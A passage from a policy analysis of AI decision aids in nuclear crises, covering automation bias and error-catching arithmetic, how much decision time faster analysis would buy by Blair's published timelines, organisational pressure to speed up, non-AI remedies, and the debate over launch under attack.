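The team's error rate without the tool would probably rise in an unfamiliar crisis too. If it rose to 25 percent, the team would still be better off without the tool. At 35 percent, the team would do slightly better with the tool, but would still be wrong almost a third of the time. To judge whether the tool helps, officials need to test it and also find out how well people perform without it in the same kind of crisis.

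People might also find errors harder to notice in an unfamiliar crisis. If they caught 10 percent of the tool's errors instead of 30 percent, the team's error rate in that crisis would rise to 39 percent.

Telling people to be more suspicious may not help. The table compares three ways of using the same tool.

| How people use the tool | Errors caught | Correct advice rejected | Team error, familiar crisis | Team error, unfamiliar crisis |
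|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 30% | 5% | 11.5% | 31% |
| With more suspicion of everything | 60% | 25% | 26.5% | 31% |
| With a better eye for its mistakes | 60% | 5% | 8.5% | 19% |

When people are suspicious of all machine advice, they catch twice the share of errors, but they also reject so much good advice that they do no better in an unfamiliar crisis and much worse in a familiar one. Decisions improve when people can tell good advice from bad. A trial of any remedy should therefore measure both the share of errors caught and the share of good advice rejected, since improving one can easily worsen the other.

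The West Point results do not give these numbers directly. The cadets switched to the wrong answer in about 8 percent of rounds with wrong advice, but they did not catch the error in all of the other 92 percent. In some of those rounds, they had chosen the wrong answer before the AI gave its advice and kept it.

The formula also assumes that anyone who catches an error then finds the right answer, and it weights all mistakes equally. Accepting a false report that an enemy is about to launch could be far worse than rejecting a sensible change to a target list, so a team could make fewer mistakes with a tool and still be more dangerous than without it.

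### Remedies and the evidence for them

The evidence for training is the most encouraging, though it comes from comparing different groups of people and not from a trial of training. The cadets followed wrong advice about ten percentage points less often than the public. In Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey, among people who had done badly when practicing, those with more background in AI were more accurate after AI advice, with accuracy rising from about 50 to nearly 70 percent.

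A short introductory course on AI might take officials from distrust to overconfidence, since people with a middling background in AI changed their answers most readily in that survey. Many senior officials may already be overconfident if they use chatbots often but have seldom seen one fail at something important. A better exercise would include wrong advice that looks convincing, and would score people on both catching it and accepting correct advice.

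Another common proposal is to show users how uncertain the advice is. The description of the adviser's testing, a simple version of this, clearly affected the cadets but had almost no effect on the comparison group. Among all 9,000 people in the earlier survey, describing an AI adviser as well tested raised switching by about 1.7 percentage points. However, the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the adviser described as well tested was no more reliable than the other. The experiments show that trained people respond to such a description, but not that it improves their decisions.

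In a planning tool, the age of the reports behind an option would probably be more useful than a confidence label, because it gives an officer something to check. The aircraft experiments did not test that kind of warning.

People can also record their own assessment before they see the machine's. This should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or suggestion one sees. Amoroso and colleagues think anchoring helps explain why people go along with AI advice. The aircraft experiments cannot show how well this works, because every participant answered before seeing the advice. This may partly explain the low rates of automation bias. People might do worse than the cadets did if the software displayed its recommendation immediately.

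People who answer before seeing the tool's output may defend a wrong answer once they have committed to it. Answering first also takes time, which is easier to find in a regional crisis than after warning of a large attack. A quicker alternative would be to keep one adviser from seeing the tool's output. If that adviser agreed with the others, the president would have some independent support for their advice. Staff could also mark each claim in a briefing that came from software, so that the president could see when several people were repeating one source.

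A second AI system would help only if it made different mistakes from the first. Suppose two tools each give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 1 percent of cases, and they will disagree in 18 percent. If they were trained on the same data and are both wrong in 5 percent of cases, they will disagree in only 10 percent, and staff will get no warning when both are wrong. Staff would also need a rule for what to do when the tools disagreed, or they might choose the answer they preferred.

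Other remedies concern the organisation more than the software. Amoroso and colleagues want commanders to divide responsibility clearly, which could reduce the fear of overriding a machine. Chatham House (2023), a London research institute, recommends exercises against overconfidence, including the "premortem", in which officials imagine that a plan has failed and try to explain why, and "red-teaming", in which a group attacks the plan from the enemy's point of view. These are sensible habits for a planning staff, but neither paper measures how much they reduce reliance on bad AI advice.

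The last remedy is to always show the president the option not to launch, which requires no AI. In a survey experiment, Weiner found that more people decided against launching when the list included that option, including some who would otherwise have picked the option with the fewest deaths. She concludes that under pressure they had not thought to ask for an option that was missing from the list. Scientific American reports the direction of the effect but no percentages.

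*Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons* (Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente) proposes listing "do not launch", "pause and verify" and non-nuclear responses on the same page as the strikes and in the same format. It also recommends checklists, independent challenges and deliberate delays to allow time for careful thought.

Supporters of prompt nuclear options could object that building in delays or listing waiting as an option would also steer a president, and that waiting is sometimes a mistake. The objection has some merit against built-in delays, which would use up part of a very short decision window. It is much weaker against listing waiting as an option, because a president already has the right to wait, and a list that leaves it out favours launching. A fair list would describe the risks of waiting as plainly as the deaths from each strike.

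## Whether faster analysis gives leaders more time, and what else would

A president can only choose to wait while there is still time to wait. Supporters of AI hope to provide more of it by finishing the analysis sooner. In a missile attack, the time for the decision is whatever the other steps leave over:

**Decision time = flight time − detection − assessment − briefing − execution**

Execution here covers everything from the president's choice to the last land-based missile leaving its silo.

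The figures here are invented. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and staff need 2 minutes to detect it, 8 to assess the attack, 4 to brief the president and 8 to carry out an order. The president then has 8 minutes to decide. Software that halved the time for assessment and briefing would save 6 minutes, giving the president 14.

Now suppose a submarine fires from near the coast and its missile takes 12 minutes to arrive. The other steps still take 22 minutes, which leaves the president 10 minutes short without the software and 4 minutes short with it. The software still saves 6 minutes, but launch under attack is impossible either way because the silo missiles could not get away before the warheads landed. The president could still retaliate later with submarines.

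### The same sum with published figures

Bruce Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) sets out a minute-by-minute schedule for a Russian missile attack. Blair, a former missile launch officer, became a leading critic of launch under attack. The table puts his figures into the equation, using the shorter of his two flight times.

| Minutes | Invented figures | With analysis halved | Blair's figures | With analysis halved |
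|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 30 | 27 | 27 |
| Detection | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Assessment | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Reaching the president and advisers | not counted | not counted | 5 | 5 |
| Briefing | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Execution | 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| **Left for the decision** | **8** | **14** | **7** | **9** |

By Blair's figures, staff spend only 4 minutes on analysis, so halving that time would save 2 minutes and even instant analysis would save only 4. The longest step before the decision is getting the president and the advisers onto the call, and halving that step would save more time than halving all the analysis.

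Blair's schedule is one expert's reconstruction, and other published figures differ. Knight-Boyle's estimates imply that the first silo missiles could leave about three minutes after the order. *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) gives at least five minutes for the launch sequence. Blair allows ten minutes, including time for crews to authenticate the order and five minutes to fire the whole force. Replacing his ten minutes with three would leave the president 14 minutes instead of 7, so outsiders' uncertainty about this step is larger than the time AI would save.

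The time available also depends on the flight time. With a 30-minute flight, Blair's schedule leaves ten minutes, which matches the "at most 10 minutes" he gave in a 2017 Japan Times article.

Faster analysis cannot provide radar evidence sooner, because radars cannot detect a missile that is still below the horizon. In Blair's schedule, they pick up the missiles between minutes 10 and 15, when the president is already deliberating. Halving the analysis time would end the briefing at minute 8 instead of minute 10, giving the president two more minutes, but the only sensor evidence during those minutes would come from satellites. When the radars finished confirming the attack at minute 15, the president would have two minutes left with or without the software.

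A president might still use those early minutes to ask what each option would do, and put off the choice until the radar data came in.

Shorter missile flights leave much less time. *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (Lewis, 2007) quotes Blair as giving a range of 12 to 30 minutes, and *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran, 2019) puts the shortest flight at eight minutes. Blair's steps before and after the decision add up to 20 minutes, so a 12-minute flight is eight minutes too short even before any time is allowed for the decision. Instant analysis would reduce that shortfall only to four minutes. Staff would probably hurry, but they would have to cut steps that have little to do with analysis. Blair also expected stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast to go undetected for their entire flight, which would leave the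 software no warning to analyse.

Chambers and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about sensors in their 2019 IDA study. They found that in a large attack, even a perfect detection system would add "only additional seconds or minutes", because the missiles' flight time sets the limit. They thought the United States could put more emphasis on preventing false alarms, by protecting the warning system against cyber attack and keeping several independent sources of information. They did think a few extra minutes would be important for a president whose location was under attack, who would have a better chance of getting away. That might also reduce the pressure to order a strike out of fear of being killed first.

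### When the window is hours or days

The gain can be much larger in a regional crisis. Suppose an adversary has used a nuclear weapon against an ally, and the president wants to be able to respond within 24 hours. Suppose also that staff need 8 hours to find out what happened, 6 to build options and agree on them, and 4 to get the forces ready. That leaves 6 hours for the decision. Halving the time for the first two steps would leave 13.

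That probably overstates what software could do, since people would spend some of those 14 hours waiting for reports and settling disagreements between headquarters. If software could do only a third of the work, but did it ten times faster than people, it would save about 4.2 hours. Making it even faster would add little, since doing the same third instantly would save only 4.7 hours. Finding more of the work that software can do well would help more.

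Four hours is still far more than the two minutes in Blair's schedule. Chambers and colleagues also expected more from improvements outside the missile-warning system and identified two areas for them.

After an enemy strike, leaders would want to know what it had destroyed, which forces each side had left, why the enemy had launched it, and how allies and the public were reacting. Software could quickly compare satellite images or gather reports on US forces. It could help less with working out the enemy's motives, and allied governments might need hours to decide on their own position. Chambers and colleagues recommend settling in advance what information leaders will need and how soon, which would help with or without AI.

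The other is "pre-tactical warning", their term for signs, before any launch, that an adversary is preparing to act. During the Cold War, US watch teams followed the daily routine of Soviet nuclear forces closely enough to notice when it changed. Chambers and colleagues found that this practice had weakened. Software that compares large amounts of data with an established routine might help to restore it, and a day's notice of enemy preparations would help leaders more than any time saved after launch.

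More warnings would also mean more false ones. Chambers and colleagues considered this tolerable because an early warning would set off planning and discussion, not a strike. Their argument is weaker if the planning includes visible steps, such as sending more submarines to sea, because the adversary might see those as preparations for an attack.

The military's doctrine for regional missile warning already accepts some false warnings to gain time, according to *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026), a study of a redacted STRATCOM document on missile warning. This is sensible if a false alarm only sends people to shelter, but more dangerous if it also starts a hurried discussion of nuclear strikes.

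### Where the saved time might go

In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, Messmer (2025) argues that AI in early warning could reduce risks by giving leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. The calculations above assume that every minute staff save goes to the president, but people could spend those minutes in other ways.

Checking the software's output would take up some of the time it saves. Amoroso and colleagues argue that people cannot tell from a good average record whether a particular warning is right, so they would have to check each one, which might use up all the time saved. In the invented example, the software saves 6 minutes. If officers need 4 minutes to check its output, the president gains 2 minutes, and if they need 6, the president gains none. Skipping the check would keep all 6 minutes, but then nobody would catch a false warning.

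Extra time also helps only if people have something to examine. Falcone and colleagues imagine a warning operator in 2028 who used to compare each alarm with the raw sensor data. His new software hides that data, so he can't investigate a warning he doubts. Designers could avoid this by keeping the raw data on the operator's screen.

Sankaran would use AI to question alarms instead of delivering them faster. He expects it to make an already fast warning system only slightly faster. He proposes training an algorithm on past false alarms to look for evidence that a new one is also false.

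His model is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose warning system reported five incoming American missiles in September 1983. Petrov judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Messmer adds that the system had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles, and that Petrov knew it was new. Faster processing of the satellite data would have given him the same false warning sooner.

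An algorithm like Sankaran's would have few false alarms to learn from, and the next fault might look nothing like the earlier ones. The algorithm might also dismiss a real attack. It would be safest to use it to generate questions for officers to answer, such as whether the size of the reported attack makes sense.

### Pressure to act faster

Faster analysis can also lead people to expect faster decisions. If a briefing that once took two hours arrives in ten minutes, commanders may schedule the next meeting sooner, and an adviser who wants more time to think may look indecisive. Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time pressure set by the situation, such as a missile's flight time, from pressure an organisation creates by expecting people to keep up with its machines.

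Their example of the second kind is Israel's targeting in Gaza. According to the disputed press accounts they use, software raised the number of proposed targets from 50 a year to 100 a day, and human review became the bottleneck. If those figures are right, the time saved in finding targets went into finding more of them, and reviewers had less time for each one.

The United States also used AI to speed up targeting in the 2026 war with Iran. Agahi discusses a strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without properly verifying the intelligence. One strike cannot show how staff used the time AI saved them. To find out, investigators would have to compare how long officers spent reviewing targets before and after they began using the software.

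Nuclear planning already has a culture of speed, even though it lacks the quotas and constant flow of targets that reportedly caused the pressure in Gaza. NTI's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* quotes Michael Hayden, a retired general and former CIA director, as saying the launch system was "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debating the decision.

Leaders also have a strategic reason to use the saved time to act sooner. Chambers and colleagues worry that an adversary might use a nuclear weapon in a regional war because it expects Washington to be too shocked or too slow to respond. They want adversaries to believe that the United States would respond quickly. A government that buys planning software for this purpose will be tempted to use the saved hours to strike sooner rather than to deliberate.

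Faster analysis could also lead rivals to act faster. Higgins warns that states might shorten everyone's decision time by rushing to automate. If an adversary believes the United States needs 12 hours to plan a strike on its mobile missiles, it might wait several hours before moving or using them. If it believes that planning now takes one hour, it may act almost immediately. The United States might then have less time to decide than before, even though its staff finished planning 11 hours sooner.

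Slowness can be valuable in a nuclear crisis. During a NATO nuclear exercise in 1983, part of the Soviet military went on unusually high alert. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, recommended against raising American readiness in response. A later review for the president's intelligence advisory board, which Sankaran quotes, called this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision". Software that promptly recommended a response to each enemy move would have made it harder for Perroots to do nothing.

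Supporters can reply that these are problems of procedure, which leaders control. Commanders who can press their staff to approve recommendations quickly can also order them to slow down. Staff could show the president the deadline for choosing each option, and avoid asking for an answer before then.

A consultation rule could better protect time for deliberation. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026) proposes that a president consult a small group of senior cabinet members and congressional leaders before any strike, when possible. It also calls for Congress to require consultation before the first use of a nuclear weapon, with possible exceptions such as an imminent nuclear attack. In a regional crisis, hours saved in planning could leave time for that discussion.

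The reply is convincing for a crisis lasting hours or days, but procedures bind the staff more than the president, who can decide at any moment, and they do not bind the adversary at all. Officials could test whether a procedure works by running the same exercise with and without the software and recording when the briefing ends and when the leader decides. If both happen earlier by the same amount with the software, it has not given the leader any more time.

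### What would help without AI

Time pressure also depends on how prepared people are and on what would happen if they waited. Chambers and colleagues examined several remedies on that basis. The last column of the table is inferred from how the planning software would work.

| Remedy | How it relieves time pressure | Would AI planning need it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis handbook | Officials settle questions before the crisis | Yes, to supply aims, limits and information needs |
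| Training for senior advisers | Advisers do not have to learn the process during the crisis | Yes, so that they can question the output |
| Better conferences | More of the window goes to useful discussion | Yes, to get the output to the president |
| Survivable forces | Waiting costs less | No, but they give people more time to check its work |
| Survivable communications | The president can still give orders after an attack | Yes, to carry current data |
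| Non-nuclear strike options | A conventional strike may do the same job | No, but they widen the choice |

They judged that better procedures and better-prepared advisers would bring the most benefit for the least cost. The crisis handbook, for instance, would require little beyond officials' time to write and update it. It could also list the kinds of response a president would never consider, so planners would not waste hours on them.

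Presidents have rarely practised responding to a nuclear attack. In October 1977, Jimmy Carter became the first president to take part in a missile-attack drill, according to the National Security Archive's *Ivory Item* (2024). The scenario was a surprise nuclear strike on the United States, and Carter may have authorised a simulated retaliation. Dan Karbler, a retired general quoted in New Politics, believes Ronald Reagan was the last president to join such an exercise. Karbler was speaking from memory, but if he is right, no president has taken part in one for more than 35 years.

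Chambers and colleagues accept that presidents are hard to schedule. They suggest annual exercises for senior advisers, with a former elected official or a close confidant of the president playing the president. An official who attends only one exercise may rely too heavily on that experience in a real crisis, and officials may fear leaks about a poor performance. Officials would also have to practise using any AI tool.

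Blair reported that senior advisers sometimes failed to join the conference call in time, in both exercises and real events, and that those who did join spoke only if the president asked for their views. A faster casualty estimate would do little to help a president whose defence secretary could not join the call.

The visual decision aid under development in 2019 would also depend on good connections. Chambers and colleagues supported it because a clear picture could leave more time to deliberate. They said it would need reliable data, little delay, and a design that suited the individual president and worked wherever the president was.

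Survivable forces relieve the pressure on leaders to decide quickly by making it less risky to wait. Chambers and colleagues considered US forces highly survivable already, mainly because of the submarines. The Obama administration looked at mobile land-based missiles as a way to give presidents more time, but chose to replace the existing silo missiles instead. Mobile missiles would be expensive, and Americans have long resisted having them on their roads and land. A cheaper step is to plan and practise sending more submarines to sea and dispersing bombers in a crisis.

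A president also has to be able to reach those forces after an attack. Chambers and colleagues found that the command system, designed mainly for a large missile attack, was less suited to a long conventional war with cyber attacks and attacks on satellites. Stronger communications would relieve the fear of losing control and keep planning software supplied with current reports.

Non-nuclear options help in fewer cases, such as strikes on mobile launchers, and in 2019 the United States had few conventional weapons fast enough for such strikes. Chambers and colleagues also warned that adversaries might respond to new conventional weapons by building more nuclear weapons, to ensure that some would survive.

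Fixing the conferences and communications should therefore come before buying planning software, which could do little if they failed. The repairs would help a president even if the software did not work.

### The dispute over launch under attack

Giving up launch under attack is the most direct way to allow a president more time after a missile warning. The president could then wait for proof and respond with the forces that survived. Blair argued for eliminating launch under attack, which leaves the least time to decide. He described the existing process as "going to war by checklist", in which leaders followed a prepared script that left little room for human or technical error.

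William Perry, a former defence secretary, became another prominent critic, though he had earlier been more cautious. In 2009 he and James Schlesinger led a bipartisan commission that rejected "de-alerting", which means physically changing missiles so that crews need hours or days to launch them. The commission instead wanted to give the American and Russian presidents more time and better information.

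Falcone and colleagues make a more recent case against launch under attack, citing simulations by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of US silo missiles would probably survive a first strike. They also argue that merely having the option creates a "premium on haste", because a president who waits may later have to answer for the missiles lost. They think machine learning might help operators handle more data, but that years of correct "no attack" reports could lead people to trust the system too much if it reported an attack.

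Chambers and colleagues want to keep the option. If Russia were confident of destroying the silo missiles on the ground, they argue, it might be more tempted to strike first. Prompt launch makes the result of such an attack less predictable. They also oppose de-alerting for three reasons:

- In a crisis, both sides might race to get their missiles ready again, and Russia might attack before the United States had finished.
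- Crews who no longer trained for immediate launch might make more mistakes.
- Russia had shown little interest in doing the same.

These objections do not all apply to the same proposal. A president could promise to ride out an attack while leaving every missile ready to fire. That would avoid the race to re-alert and the loss of crew skill, though Russia might still conclude that the silos were easier targets. Chambers and colleagues warn that adversaries might learn of the promise even if the president kept it secret.

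The phrase "hair trigger" also confuses the debate. Deborah Rosenblum, a Biden nominee to a senior Pentagon post, said that the readiness of U.S. ICBMs left presidents no time for a considered decision. In response, the Heritage Foundation's *Our ICBMs Are Not On “Hair Trigger” Alert* called "hair trigger" a false description, citing Admiral Charles Richard, then the STRATCOM commander. The missiles are well protected against accidental launch, and crews keep them aimed at the open ocean by default. But those safeguards do not address Rosenblum's complaint, because they do not give a president more time to decide on a deliberate launch.

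In *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations after President Trump's 2025 speech to the United Nations, Erin Dumbacher says the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launch under attack. The Trump administration could keep or change that approach. Dumbacher says a mistaken launch is arguably a greater risk today than a massive attack by another nuclear power, but she thinks major changes to the policy on retaliation are unlikely.

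A compromise would let the president decide at once but delay the strike. James Winnefeld, a retired admiral and former NORAD commander, proposed this "decide under attack" policy in a 2019 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. He wanted to reduce the risks of failing to answer a real attack and of responding to a false alarm. According to Falcone and colleagues, the president could order a strike for a later time. Crews would carry it out even if the president died or lost contact, and the president could cancel it if the warning proved false.

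The danger is that a cancellation might not get through. Suppose, with invented figures, that a president facing a convincing false alarm would now order an immediate launch 10 percent of the time. Under the new policy, the president might order a delayed strike 80 percent of the time, because it seems safer, and never an immediate one. If 5 percent of cancellations failed, 4 percent of false alarms would lead to a mistaken strike. If 15 percent failed, 12 percent would, which is worse than the current 10 percent.

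Falcone and colleagues reply that communications should still work after a false alarm, because no attack has damaged them. They accept that an enemy might fake an attack across several systems and then block the cancellation. Dumbacher thinks the military is unlikely to adopt the idea because of its effects on deterrence and allies' confidence.

The disagreement is largely about how much the silo missiles add to deterrence when submarines can already retaliate. The IDA study gives critics some support. It found that Russia would almost certainly be unable to destroy a large part of the US nuclear force unless it became much better at finding submarines. If so, Russia would have little to gain from a first strike even if the silo missiles stayed in their silos. Chambers and colleagues answer that US survival would be at stake in such an attack, and that the chance of a massive launch on a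 false alarm is already extremely low. Nobody has measured either risk well enough to settle the disagreement.

While launch under attack remains an option, software can give the president perhaps two more minutes to decide, by Blair's figures. Faster analysis could help much more if the president rode out the attack, because staff would then have hours to establish who had attacked and which forces were left. They would need computers and communications that still worked after nuclear explosions.
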